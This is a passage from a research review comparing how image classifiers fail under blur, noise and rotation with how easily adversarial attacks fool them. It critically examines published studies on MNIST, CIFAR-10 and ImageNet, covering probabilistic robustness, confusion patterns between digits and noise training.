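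Random changes need to be far longer than the attack to cause errors, but they caused many more errors than they would have if the decision boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10, random changes ten times as long as the attack fooled the network at least once on 40.6% of images. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the true distance to it, this would have happened on about 3 images in 100,000.

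The most likely explanation is that the attack overestimated the distances, because it followed only one gradient direction per image. If the true distances were 60% of the measured ones, a flat boundary would produce at least one error on more than half of the images. Curved boundaries could also contribute. This check is hard to repeat for Fashion-MNIST because Sutton and colleagues copied each grey image into three colour channels, and it isn't clear whether all three received the same noise.

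In two examples from Sutton and colleagues, noise also seems to have revealed nearby errors that a weak attack missed. Random changes of length 19.4 made a network misclassify a picture of a cat 83 times out of 2,000. The formula from Ford and colleagues puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.61, but the attack needed a change of length 1.94. For a picture of an aeroplane, the formula gives 0.20 and the attack needed 0.39. These images aren't typical, because Sutton and colleagues chose them to illustrate random changes that worked. They also let pixel values leave the valid range.

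An earlier MNIST experiment, reported in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), also found that classifications of digits are very stable under noise. Tabacof and Valle made adversarial versions of 125 test digits for each of two classifiers, one linear and one convolutional. They then added noise to the original digits, scaled to the variance of the adversarial change, and classified 100 noisy copies at each strength. They concluded that robustness to noise doesn't imply robustness to attack.

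That is right, but the flat-boundary formula also predicts it. When noise on a digit is only as long as the smallest adversarial change, crossing the boundary takes a 28-standard-deviation event. The experiment would count against the formula only if the digits had stayed stable under much stronger noise. Tabacof and Valle also found that some labels changed at low noise levels while others hardly changed at all. A tester would need this variation to rank digits by vulnerability.

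### Probabilistic robustness

More recent work treats stability under random changes as a goal in its own right, called probabilistic robustness. For an image x with true label y, it is

$$PR(x)=P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where δ is a random change from a stated distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the proportion of possible changes that are not adversarial examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a middle ground between average-case and worst-case robustness, in which a classifier has to withstand most changes but not all of them. In metamorphic terms, it is one minus the failure rate across the noisy follow-up images of one source image.

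The largest comparison of the two kinds of robustness is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, who trained 229 networks on seven datasets, including MNIST. They measured probabilistic robustness with 100 random changes per image, using only images that the network had classified correctly. These are their results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise up to a stated limit per pixel:

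| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network handled mild noise almost perfectly but failed completely under attack. The linear example shows how this can happen. With 3,072 equal-sized weights, an attack moves the margin about 96 times as far as typical uniform noise with the same limit per pixel. If an image's margin is 20 times the typical effect of the noise, the noise will practically never cause a misclassification, but the attack always will.

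Stronger noise separates the networks better, but it still can't reliably identify the robust ones. At noise level 0.12, the noise-trained network did much better than the ordinary one but was no harder to attack. Accuracy also varied widely among ordinary networks with different architectures. At the same noise level, ResNet-18 was right 47% of the time and the vision transformer ViT-Large 88%, yet both had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. This may partly be a floor effect, since two networks that both score zero could still differ in the smallest perturbation needed to fool them.

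Zhang, Wang and their co-authors conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect, while training for probabilistic robustness does not bring the same benefit against attacks. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random changes.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, offer a theoretical link. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and show that maximising it leads to a weighted form of adversarial training, which gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. They state the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but the terms cancel to leave something simpler:

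$$PR(x)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss on any misclassified image}}$$

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is small. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because its true class can't have a probability above one half. If the average loss under noise is 0.05, at least about 93% of the noisy copies must be classified correctly.

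The bound explains why reducing the loss around an image reduces its errors under noise. A small average loss doesn't show that the classifier is adversarially robust at that image, because the average can be tiny even when an error lies very close to the image.

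## Whether images that fail metamorphic tests are easier to attack

We can't tell from the geometry of noise whether a digit that fails under blur or rotation is also easy to attack. Finding out requires running both the metamorphic tests and the attacks on the same classifier, and no published study seems to have compared the two sets of failures on MNIST. Wildandyawan and Nishi ran no attacks. Ford and colleagues came closest, but they compared attack distances only with errors under noise, and they used colour photographs.

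Researchers lack direct evidence and have reached opposite conclusions. Ford and colleagues describe adversarial examples and errors on noisy images as two forms of the same phenomenon. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024) says that metamorphic tests and attacks involve different types of robustness, because the tests use benign changes and attackers use malicious ones. But benign and malicious changes differ in purpose, and an image of a digit close to a class boundary could be misclassified after either.

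The indirect evidence makes it likely that images that fail metamorphic tests tend to be easier to attack. But most of this evidence comes from other datasets, and none of it shows whether the failures still predict vulnerability among images with the same margin.

### Images that fail in every network

The best data on which images fail come from Zhong and colleagues, who trained three network architectures on each of CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They scored each image by its neighbour accuracy, the share of its copies that the network classified correctly after random rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels.

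The scores varied a lot between images. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.5. About two-thirds of the Fashion-MNIST test images scored below 0.75, probably in part because those networks were trained only on unaltered images, while the CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on slightly shifted ones.

The same images tended to be fragile in different networks. Between two architectures, neighbour accuracy changed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. Zhong and colleagues conclude that fragility seems to be a property of the image. The SVHN figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because about two-thirds of those images scored above 0.75 and many had little room to differ. The Fashion-MNIST figure is stronger evidence because low scores were common in that dataset.

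They also report correlations of up to 0.998 between architectures, but these compare how many images fall into each band of scores. Two networks could have identical counts in every band and still fail on completely different images. The counts may also agree because all the networks for a dataset were trained on the same images.

Zhong and colleagues didn't attack any of these networks, so their scores can't be compared with adversarial distances. But they found that fragile images tend to lie near class boundaries, which gives a reason to expect a link between fragility and adversarial vulnerability. Using the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, they compared each image's distance to the centre of its own class with its distance to the nearest other class centre. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the fragile images were closer to another class by more than half a standard deviation.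 They note that other researchers had also found adversarial examples near class boundaries.

That parallel is weaker than it sounds, because an attack that minimizes the change to an image stops just past the boundary. The adversarial example it produces will therefore lie near a boundary wherever the source image started. Showing that fragile images are easier to attack requires evidence that fragile source images have short adversarial distances, measured in pixels and not in the network's internal features.

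Zhong and colleagues included images that the network misclassified without any rotation, so anyone using the scores for this purpose would also need to remove those images. The CIFAR-10 networks got 9% to 11% of the unaltered test images wrong, so such images could make up around half of those that scored below 0.5. They need no attack to be misclassified, so leaving them in would make the association look stronger than it is.

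Given the agreement between networks, it would be useful for the missing study to test whether one network's rotation scores predict another network's adversarial distances. If they predict those distances almost as well as the second network's own scores do, then metamorphic failures mainly identify difficult images. A tester could still use the failures to find digits that are easy to attack, but would learn little from them about the particular network.

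### How misclassified images look inside the network

Another approach is to compare what happens inside the network when it misclassifies an image. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, did this for rotated images and one Fashion-MNIST network. A computational profile is the list of activation levels that an image produces in the network's neurons. They used only the second-to-last layer and measured how unusual a profile was for the class that the network chose:

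$$\text{distance}(x)=-\sum_i \log p_i(x)$$

Here p_i(x) is how often neuron i has an activation level similar to its level for image x, as estimated from the training images of that class. A low distance means that the image's activations are typical of the class.

Merlo and colleagues rotated training images until the network misclassified them, within limits that they had set by looking at the results. They compared 9,920 of these failures with the training images, the test images and 60,000 images of purely random pixels. The table gives the average distance for four of the ten classes. The last column, calculated from their effect sizes, is the chance that a misclassified rotated image has a higher distance than a training image:

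| Class chosen by the network | Training | Test | Misclassified after rotation | Random pixels | Rotated higher than training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandal | 595 | 633 | 675 | None | 63% |
| Pullover | 437 | 457 | 642 | 1,604 | 70% |
| T-shirt | 458 | 481 | 1,366 | 1,702 | 94% |
| Trousers | 534 | 567 | 1,673 | 2,658 | 99.7% |

In every class to which the network assigned any random images, the rotated images had a lower average distance than the random ones. Many of the misclassified images therefore produced activations closer to those of ordinary clothes than random pixels did. This is an easy test to pass, because the random images don't show any clothes, even though the network labelled 79% of them as shirts.

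The differences between classes are more interesting. Images that the network wrongly labelled as trousers were almost always unusual for that class, while those it wrongly labelled as sandals were hard to tell from real sandals. (Merlo and colleagues call the sandal distributions statistically indistinguishable from normal ones, but their own test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The difference is small, but it isn't zero.)

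They suggest that the misclassified rotated images could serve as adversarial attacks, since a defence that rejects unusual profiles would miss many of them. They may be right about the defence, but they didn't compute profiles for adversarial examples and left the comparison to future work. Even matching profiles would only show that the two kinds of altered image are similar. A tester also needs to know about the source images, because an attacker starts from them.

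Studies that try to detect attacks have the same limitation. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) reports that a network's output probabilities fluctuate more under simple transformations for misclassified images, adversarial or not, than for correctly classified ones. One detector can look for both natural and adversarial errors. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) also uses transformations to tell adversarial examples from unaltered images.

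These results fit the idea that both errors occur near class boundaries, where a small change can alter the label again. But the detectors run on images that have already been attacked. To test whether metamorphic failures predict vulnerability, researchers would have to apply the same transformations to clean images, record how much the probabilities fluctuate, and then attack those images.

### Which wrong digit comes out

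If blur and an attack move a digit across the same nearby decision boundary, they should tend to produce the same wrong label. Published MNIST results allow a rough comparison of the wrong labels.

For attacks, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40 steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They let the attack produce any wrong digit and counted which ones came out. For degradations, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, applied 12 kinds, including blur, fog and noise, to the MNIST test set at ten strengths each. This gave 1.2 million degraded images. They present most of their matrix as a colour chart but name some digit pairs in the text:

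| True digit | Two most common wrong labels under attack | Wrong labels that Sikar and colleagues single out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39.3%), 2 (22.8%) | |
| 1 | 7 (33.0%), 4 (23.7%) | |
| 2 | 7 (26.0%), 3 (25.0%) | |
| 3 | 5 (77.0%), 7 (8.4%) | 5 and 7 (unaltered images) |
| 4 | 9 (53.5%), 8 (10.5%) | |
| 5 | 9 (39.1%), 3 (38.6%) | |
| 6 | 5 (65.8%), 0 (13.8%) | |
| 7 | 3 (39.3%), 9 (22.5%) | 2 (unaltered and degraded images) |
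| 8 | 3 (38.0%), 5 (24.1%) | 0, 6 and 9 (unaltered images) |
| 9 | 4 (47.5%), 8 (19.2%) | 7 (unaltered images only) |

The wrong labels that come from ordinary errors and those that come from attacks overlap partially at best in the network that Sikar and colleagues tested. A misread 3 most often became a 5 or a 7 in both cases. However, the network often misread unaltered 8s as 0 or 6, while those two labels account for only 3.2% of the attacked 8s.

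The text has enough detail to compare three errors on degraded digits with the same errors under attack. For degraded digits, the value in the matrix is high for 7s misread as 2s, not high for 9s misread as 7s, and relatively low for 1s misread as 8s. Under attack, these errors were about equally common, at 15.4%, 16.2% and 20.8%, respectively. So the available results don't show that degradations and attacks make the classifier confuse the same pairs of digits.

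They don't rule it out either, because the two sets of numbers measure different things. Each value in the matrix is

$$L_{y,c}=\frac{1/D_{y,c}}{\sum_{k\neq y}1/D_{y,k}}$$

Sikar and colleagues calculated D for a true digit y and a wrong digit c by comparing the network's ten output probabilities for every image of y with the typical probabilities for c, and keeping the smallest distance. Each D therefore depends on a single image out of roughly 120,000. If the network labeled one badly blurred 7 as a 2 with near certainty, that pair could get the highest value in its row, even if thousands of other 7s were labeled as 9s. The network's average accuracy at the greatest strength was only 49%, so some of the most extreme images may no longer have been readable. Counting the errors on readable images would be much more useful.

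The figures for unaltered images are real counts, but they are small because the network's 98.46% accuracy leaves only 154 errors spread over 90 possible pairs. In the attack figures, the final label may differ from the one just across the nearest boundary, because PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and a budget of 0.3 is several times what is usually needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network. The two studies also used different networks.

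Even perfect agreement between pairs would be weak evidence about single images, because degradations and attacks could turn completely different 4s into 9s.

An experiment with human readers illustrates how much the digits' shapes may matter. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people looked at 100 adversarially altered MNIST digits and guessed which wrong digit the network had chosen. The guesses beat chance for 89% of the people and 73% of the images. People may have seen what the attack added, but knowing which digits look alike would also help. On the attack results from Zheng and colleagues, someone who ignored the alterations and always named the most common wrong label for each digit would be right about 46% of the time, assuming equal numbers of each digit, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine wrong digits.

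A fair test would compare the wrong labels image by image and measure whether they match more often than they do after shuffling the attack labels among images of the same digit. It would also have to handle images whose degraded copies receive several different wrong labels. Zhong and colleagues found this for fragile images. In one example, a network labelled rotated copies of a bird as an airplane, a cat and a dog.

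They measured the variety of labels with the Simpson index, the sum of the squared shares of each label, which is 1 when every copy gets the same label. Its rank correlation with neighbour accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.98, and they concluded that the more often an image's copies fail, the more varied the wrong labels become. Much of that correlation comes from the index's formula, which also counts the correct label. If every misclassified copy gets the same wrong label, the index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 when 90% of the copies are classified correctly and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 when 60% are. The index falls with accuracy even though the wrong labels don't vary at all. It is therefore still unclear how often degraded copies of one digit get the same wrong label.

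### Whether the errors share a cause

Zheng and colleagues think attacks favour certain wrong digits because reusing a digit's strokes is easier than building a new digit from nothing. They trained an image generator to turn the activations at each layer of the MNIST network into a picture of a digit. For an attacked 7, the pictures gradually curved into a 3. When they fed such pictures back to the network, it correctly classified 52.6% of those made from the first layer but 3.5% of those made from the last.

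If this explanation is right, an adversarial change acts inside the network somewhat like moving or bending strokes, which is also what rotation, shear and changes of stroke length do. However, Zheng and colleagues trained the generator to produce pictures that match the network's final label, so pictures of the wrong digit were likely to appear by the last layers, whatever the attack had done. They also did not generate pictures for degraded digits.

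Evidence against a shared cause comes from Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*. They analysed how parts of an image work together to support the correct label. For two patches i and j, and a set S of other patches that stay visible while the rest of the image is masked, the interaction is

$$\Delta f(i,j,S)=f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)$$

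where f is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose two patches each show half of a wheel. If either half raises the log-odds of "car" by 0.5 but both together raise them by 2, the interaction is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A negative value means that the patches support the correct class less together than their separate effects would suggest. The size of S is called the order. Low-order interactions involve small fragments seen almost alone, and high-order interactions involve fragments seen with most of the image around them.

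Sumiyasu and colleagues calculated these values for sets of 50 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the three kinds of error looked different:

- On unaltered photographs, the interactions were about the same whether the network was right or wrong.
- On adversarial examples, the high-order interactions became strongly negative.
- On foggy photographs, the low-order interactions weakened, while the high-order ones became moderately stronger.

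They conclude that the two types of error have different causes. In their account, fog destroys local detail the network relied on, while an attack creates misleading patterns across the whole image.

The two changes differed in strength as well as in kind, so it's hard to know how much of the contrast comes from the type of error. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, but in a separate test, 2/255 was enough to fool ResNet-18 on all 1,000 images. An attack that barely crossed the decision boundary might have left a much milder pattern. Sumiyasu and colleagues also used only the most severe level of fog.

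In three of the four networks they tested, Gaussian noise produced a pattern of interactions similar to fog's. Yet they cite earlier findings that adversarial training makes networks better at handling noise but worse with fog. If two degradations can have similar interactions but respond in opposite ways to adversarial training, the interactions are a poor guide to which degradations are related to attacks.

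This analysis is also compatible with the view of Ford and colleagues. Their formula concerns an image's distance from the boundary, while the interactions describe the altered image after it has crossed. Both noise and an attack could easily push a photograph across a nearby boundary, yet the interactions in the two altered images could still differ. Different patterns on the altered images therefore don't rule out a strong association between failures on the same source images.

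The work on sensitive regions uses gradients to find metamorphic failures, which at first seems to favour a shared cause. Torikoshi, Nishi and Takahashi (2023), in *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI*, altered one square of 10 by 10 pixels at a time in 999 ImageNet photographs that the network VGG16 had classified correctly. They inverted the square's colours, blacked it out, changed its brightness, blurred it or added noise. They chose the squares with Grad-CAM, a method that calculates which regions of an image contribute most to a given label.

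| How they chose the square | Follow-up images | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,497,500 | 5.48% |
| In regions important for the predicted label | 85,305 | 10.37% |

Choosing important regions nearly doubled the failure rate. The rate also rose steadily with a region's importance, with a correlation of 0.90, but that correlation was calculated across groups of regions and gives little evidence of how well importance predicts a single failure. Photographs with larger important regions contributed more squares, so part of the difference could come from the test sampling some photographs more than others.

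Grad-CAM and attacks such as PGD both use gradients, but PGD uses them to decide how to change each pixel, while Grad-CAM uses those at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the regions that support a label. In one example, a small black square on a gazelle's face changed the label to "lion", while a much larger square on the background had no effect. Covering the most informative part of an animal should make it harder for almost any classifier to identify, including one that resists tiny pixel changes well.

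Torikoshi and colleagues left out attacks because they considered choosing how to change a region to cause an error a test of security, not reliability. Their experiment also compares regions within photographs, so it doesn't show whether the photographs that failed most often were the easiest to attack. A tester could use their method to help answer that question on MNIST by comparing the failure rate in each digit image's important regions with that image's minimum adversarial distance, using the failure rate for random squares as a baseline.

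## Whether classifiers that handle degraded images better also resist attack

Suppose a tester has several digit classifiers and picks the one with the fewest misrecognitions. Finding out whether it is also the hardest to attack means comparing whole classifiers, so the most useful studies test many of them. The large studies all use colour images, so their results may not carry over to digits.

### Networks with ordinary training

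In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested the largest collection of networks, all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201. These small networks differ only in the operations connecting a few internal nodes. They all had the same training, with random flips and crops but no degraded or adversarial images. Jung and colleagues measured each network's accuracy under four attacks at several L-infinity budgets, and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 degradations at five strengths each.

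They report how each kind of score relates to accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), but not how the two kinds relate to each other. Since they published every network's results, anyone could calculate the missing correlations in a few minutes.

Some of their other results do bear on the question. They ran automated searches for good architectures, aiming either for clean accuracy or for accuracy under FGSM. These are the average results for one search method, with all attacks at a budget of 1/255:

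| Search aimed for | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive PGD | Square Attack | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% | 56.90% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% | 56.57% |

Searching for classifiers with high FGSM accuracy also improved accuracy under the other two gradient attacks, but accuracy on degraded images fell slightly. The other three search methods gave the same result. A tester would do the reverse, selecting classifiers for accuracy on degraded images and hoping they also resist attack. Accuracy on degraded images also had little room to improve, because the best CIFAR-10-C score in the catalogue is 58.55%.

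Swapping a single operation in the most accurate architecture sometimes raised its average accuracy under attack, but every swap that did so lowered its accuracy on degraded images. However, larger networks tended to do better on both tests. Among 408 architectures of equal size, the 20 best under attack and the 20 best on degraded images shared several design features.

Jung and colleagues found that, at medium strength, different degradations ranked the architectures in mostly unrelated orders. This limits how well degradations can predict attack results. If 15 degradation scores were uncorrelated with each other, their squared correlations with attack results could add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation couldn't exceed √(1/15), or about 0.26. The real limit is looser because some of the degradations are related. Not all of them can be good predictors, though one or two, such as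 noise, still could be.

Rankings of architectures by accuracy under attack weren't very stable across datasets either. Under the multi-step attacks, an architecture's accuracy on one image dataset had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with its accuracy on another, so a ranking of CIFAR-10 networks may not hold for digits.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an experiment on one type of network, the vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The experiment varied one feature, forcing the networks' internal representations through narrower and narrower layers. As the layers narrowed, accuracy on the degraded images of CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell too. Accuracy under attack showed no matching drop, but it was low throughout and may have had little room to fall.

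### Hundreds of ImageNet networks

*Beyond Accuracy* compares 326 ImageNet networks. The degradation score is a network's average accuracy on degraded photographs divided by its clean accuracy. The attack score combines the network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD, also divided by clean accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores wasn't statistically significant. With 326 independent networks, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant, so the overall relationship is probably weak.

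The collection is very mixed, though, and includes adversarially trained networks. Comparisons between matched groups are more informative. Here are five that don't involve adversarial training:

| Change | Attack score | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|
| From convolutional networks to transformers | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| From ordinary training to fine-tuning after training without labels | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
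| From a smaller to a larger training set (transformers) | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| From ordinary training to partly labelled data | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| From ordinary training to a long modern training recipe, A1 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

The two scores moved in the same direction in six of the study's nine such comparisons and in opposite directions in the other three. Some of the differences are tiny, so this is at best weak evidence of a link.

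The A1 result is suspicious. A degradation score of 0.06 means an accuracy of about 5% on degraded photographs, while *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports 21.1% for AlexNet, a far less accurate network from 2012. The attack score of 0.47 is also surprisingly high for networks without adversarial training. A measurement error in either number would affect the overall result, because networks with very high attack scores and very low degradation scores pull the correlation down.

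In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, so architecture could not affect the results. They attacked the models using PGD with an L-infinity budget of only 0.5/255, because ordinary networks fail almost completely at larger budgets. Accuracy under PGD had no significant correlation with most of their other benchmarks, which included two sets of degraded photographs.

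The attack may have been weak, however. Each step was 2/255, four times the budget, so every step moved a pixel to one end of its permitted range, and the attack couldn't take the small steps that make PGD stronger than FGSM. Some of the 48 networks also had adversarial training, so the result doesn't isolate networks with ordinary training.

### How clean accuracy affects the comparison

Networks with higher clean accuracy usually make fewer errors on degraded images too. The correlation between degradation scores and attack scores therefore depends partly on whether more accurate networks are easier or harder to attack.

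Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, concluded that they are easier to attack. They tested 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to NASNet (2017), on a common set of 1,000 photographs, leaving out any that a network already misclassified. For each photograph, they looked for the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong label. For six of the networks, the L-infinity distance closely followed

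$$\text{distance}=0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$$

This gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, which is 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which is 82.7% accurate.

This is less impressive because they chose six networks that are all on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises along such a frontier. The other networks fit this pattern less well. MobileNet-0.50-160 has an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but it was one of the easiest to attack, while AlexNet was the hardest. Su and colleagues also found that networks from the same design family had similar robustness. The 18 networks come from seven families, so they provide fewer than 18 independent observations.

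The formula also fails for newer networks, since it predicts a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, EVA02-B/14 has 88% accuracy and keeps 21% of it under attack, while a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy keeps only 3%. Accuracy and attack score were positively correlated across all 326 networks.

Su and colleagues didn't test degraded images, but the more accurate of their six networks would probably misrecognize fewer such images and yet be easier to attack. A tester who picked the network with the fewest misrecognitions would then pick a vulnerable one. Choosing the same way among newer networks might yield a robust one. Neither result would show that tolerance of blur or noise is related to resistance to attack.

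### Training on ten degradations

A more direct test is to train a network on degraded images and then attack it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici did this in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), using 10,000 ImageNet photographs in each of five classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish). They mainly used ResNet-18 and report that ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions.

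They started with 17 degradations and dropped two, JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding of pixel values), because these barely affected accuracy. A network trained on any one of three kinds of noise handled the other two almost perfectly, and the same was largely true of four kinds of blur, so they kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur. That left ten degradations: Gaussian noise, blur, contrast loss, brightness changes, colour changes, translation, rotation, vertical flips, partial covering and interference patterns. Each one except flips, which have no strength setting, ranged in strength from the point where accuracy began to fall to the point where the change became visually disturbing to people.

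They then compared a standard network with one trained on all ten. Each score is the accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy:

| Test | Standard network | Trained on ten degradations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Average of all ten degradations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
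| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, made on another network | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| PGD, made on another network | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The last two rows show whether adversarial examples made using a different network, VGG, also fooled the ResNet. Versions of FGSM and PGD that targeted the least likely class gave similar results. The training almost eliminated the effect of the degradations but didn't make the network any harder to attack.

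Laugros and colleagues also tested whether four adversarially trained networks handled degraded images better than a standard network. The four averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the ten degradations, compared with 0.85 for the standard network. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

That conclusion is too strong for this design. The direct attacks left both networks with almost no accuracy, so a modest improvement wouldn't have shown up. The attack budgets ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is large for photographs. If training had doubled every image's minimum adversarial distance from 0.001 to 0.002, the scores would have stayed at zero.

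The attacks made on VGG are better evidence because they left the classifiers plenty of room to improve, and the classifiers did not improve. But these attacks measure whether images altered to fool one network also fool another, which is different from measuring how small a change is enough to fool a network.

The results also differed widely between degradations. The adversarially trained networks scored much higher than the standard one on noise (0.91 to 0.96, versus 0.81) and blur (0.91 to 0.94, versus 0.78), but lower on contrast loss (0.73 to 0.78, versus 0.87) and translation (0.81 to 0.83, versus 0.89). These differences happen to cancel out in the averages. A different set of ten degradations could easily have given the adversarially trained networks a higher or lower average than the standard one, so the equal averages aren't evidence of independence.

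Training on all ten at once also makes it impossible to tell which degradations, if any, help against attacks. Laugros and colleagues had already trained networks on a single kind of noise or blur, but they don't report attacking those networks. Their experiment with all ten does show that a network can improve greatly on a broad set of degradations and still be defenceless against attacks of this size.

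### Training on noise

Noise has the clearest geometric link to adversarial distance of all the degradations, so we would most expect training on noise to affect resistance to attack. Rusak and colleagues tested this on digits and photographs. They took ordinarily trained networks and trained them further, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to half of the images.

In a second method, they trained the classifier against a small generator network, which learned to produce noise that caused as many errors as possible. The generator had to treat every pixel independently, so it couldn't produce a pattern aimed at a particular image. It could only change the distribution of the noise, for example by concentrating it in a few strongly altered pixels. The noise is therefore harder for the classifier than Gaussian noise but much less targeted than an adversarial example.

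They attacked the digit networks with an L2 budget of 1.5 and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. For ImageNet, the budgets were about 0.12 and 0.001:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on degraded images | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 86.9% | 73.2% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 99.3% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 73.6% |
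| MNIST, optimised noise | 99.4% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet, optimised noise | 75.7% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 28.6% |

Noise training improved both kinds of robustness on both datasets, and clean accuracy barely changed. On digits, Gaussian noise training cut the error rate under the L2 attack from 26.8% to 10.8%.

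Laugros and colleagues most likely saw no such benefit because their attacks had larger budgets. Their weakest attack could change each pixel five times as much as the L-infinity attack on ImageNet here, and even this smaller attack left the ordinary ResNet-50 with only 18% accuracy. Budgets could also explain earlier failures of noise training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked noise-trained maxout networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.25 instead of 0.1. Noise training seems to move the nearest adversarial examples somewhat farther away, which helps against small attacks but makes little difference against large ones. Adversarial training helps much more. It gave an ImageNet network 58.5% accuracy at the same L-infinity budget.

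The size of the gains is uncertain. The ordinary digit network kept 73.2% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, while the one that Schott and colleagues attacked with many methods kept only 8%. The networks are different, but the gap is so wide that the attack may have missed some closer adversarial examples. Both attacks follow gradients, and Rusak and colleagues don't report a gradient-free attack as a check. Their ImageNet attack looks stronger. It reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 18.1% accuracy with about half the budget that Gavrikov and Keuper needed to reach 18.4%. This also supports the suspicion that Gavrikov and Keuper's attack was weak.

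Noise tolerance and attack resistance can improve together but by very different amounts. Rusak and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise it took to make each ImageNet network misclassify a typical photograph. The median L2 length of the noise was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after Gaussian noise training and 136.7 after training on optimised noise. If the decision boundaries were flat, adversarial distances would have grown in the same proportion. But moving from Gaussian to optimised noise training, which nearly doubled noise tolerance, raised accuracy under the L2 attack by only 1.1 points. A tester who measured only noise tolerance would have ranked the three networks correctly but greatly overestimated the difference in attack resistance between the last two.

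### Which degradations changed along with attack resistance

The digit results also show which degradations would have alerted a tester to the improvement in attack resistance. These are the accuracies on 12 of the 15 MNIST-C degradations, before and after Gaussian noise training:

| Type of change | Degradation | Ordinary | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shot noise | 98% | 99% |
| | Impulse noise | 96% | 99% |
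| Blur | Glass blur | 96% | 98% |
| | Motion blur | 94% | 97% |
| Brightness and contrast | Brightness | 88% | 98% |
| | Fog | 50% | 91% |
| Geometric | Shear | 98% | 98% |
| | Scale | 95% | 95% |
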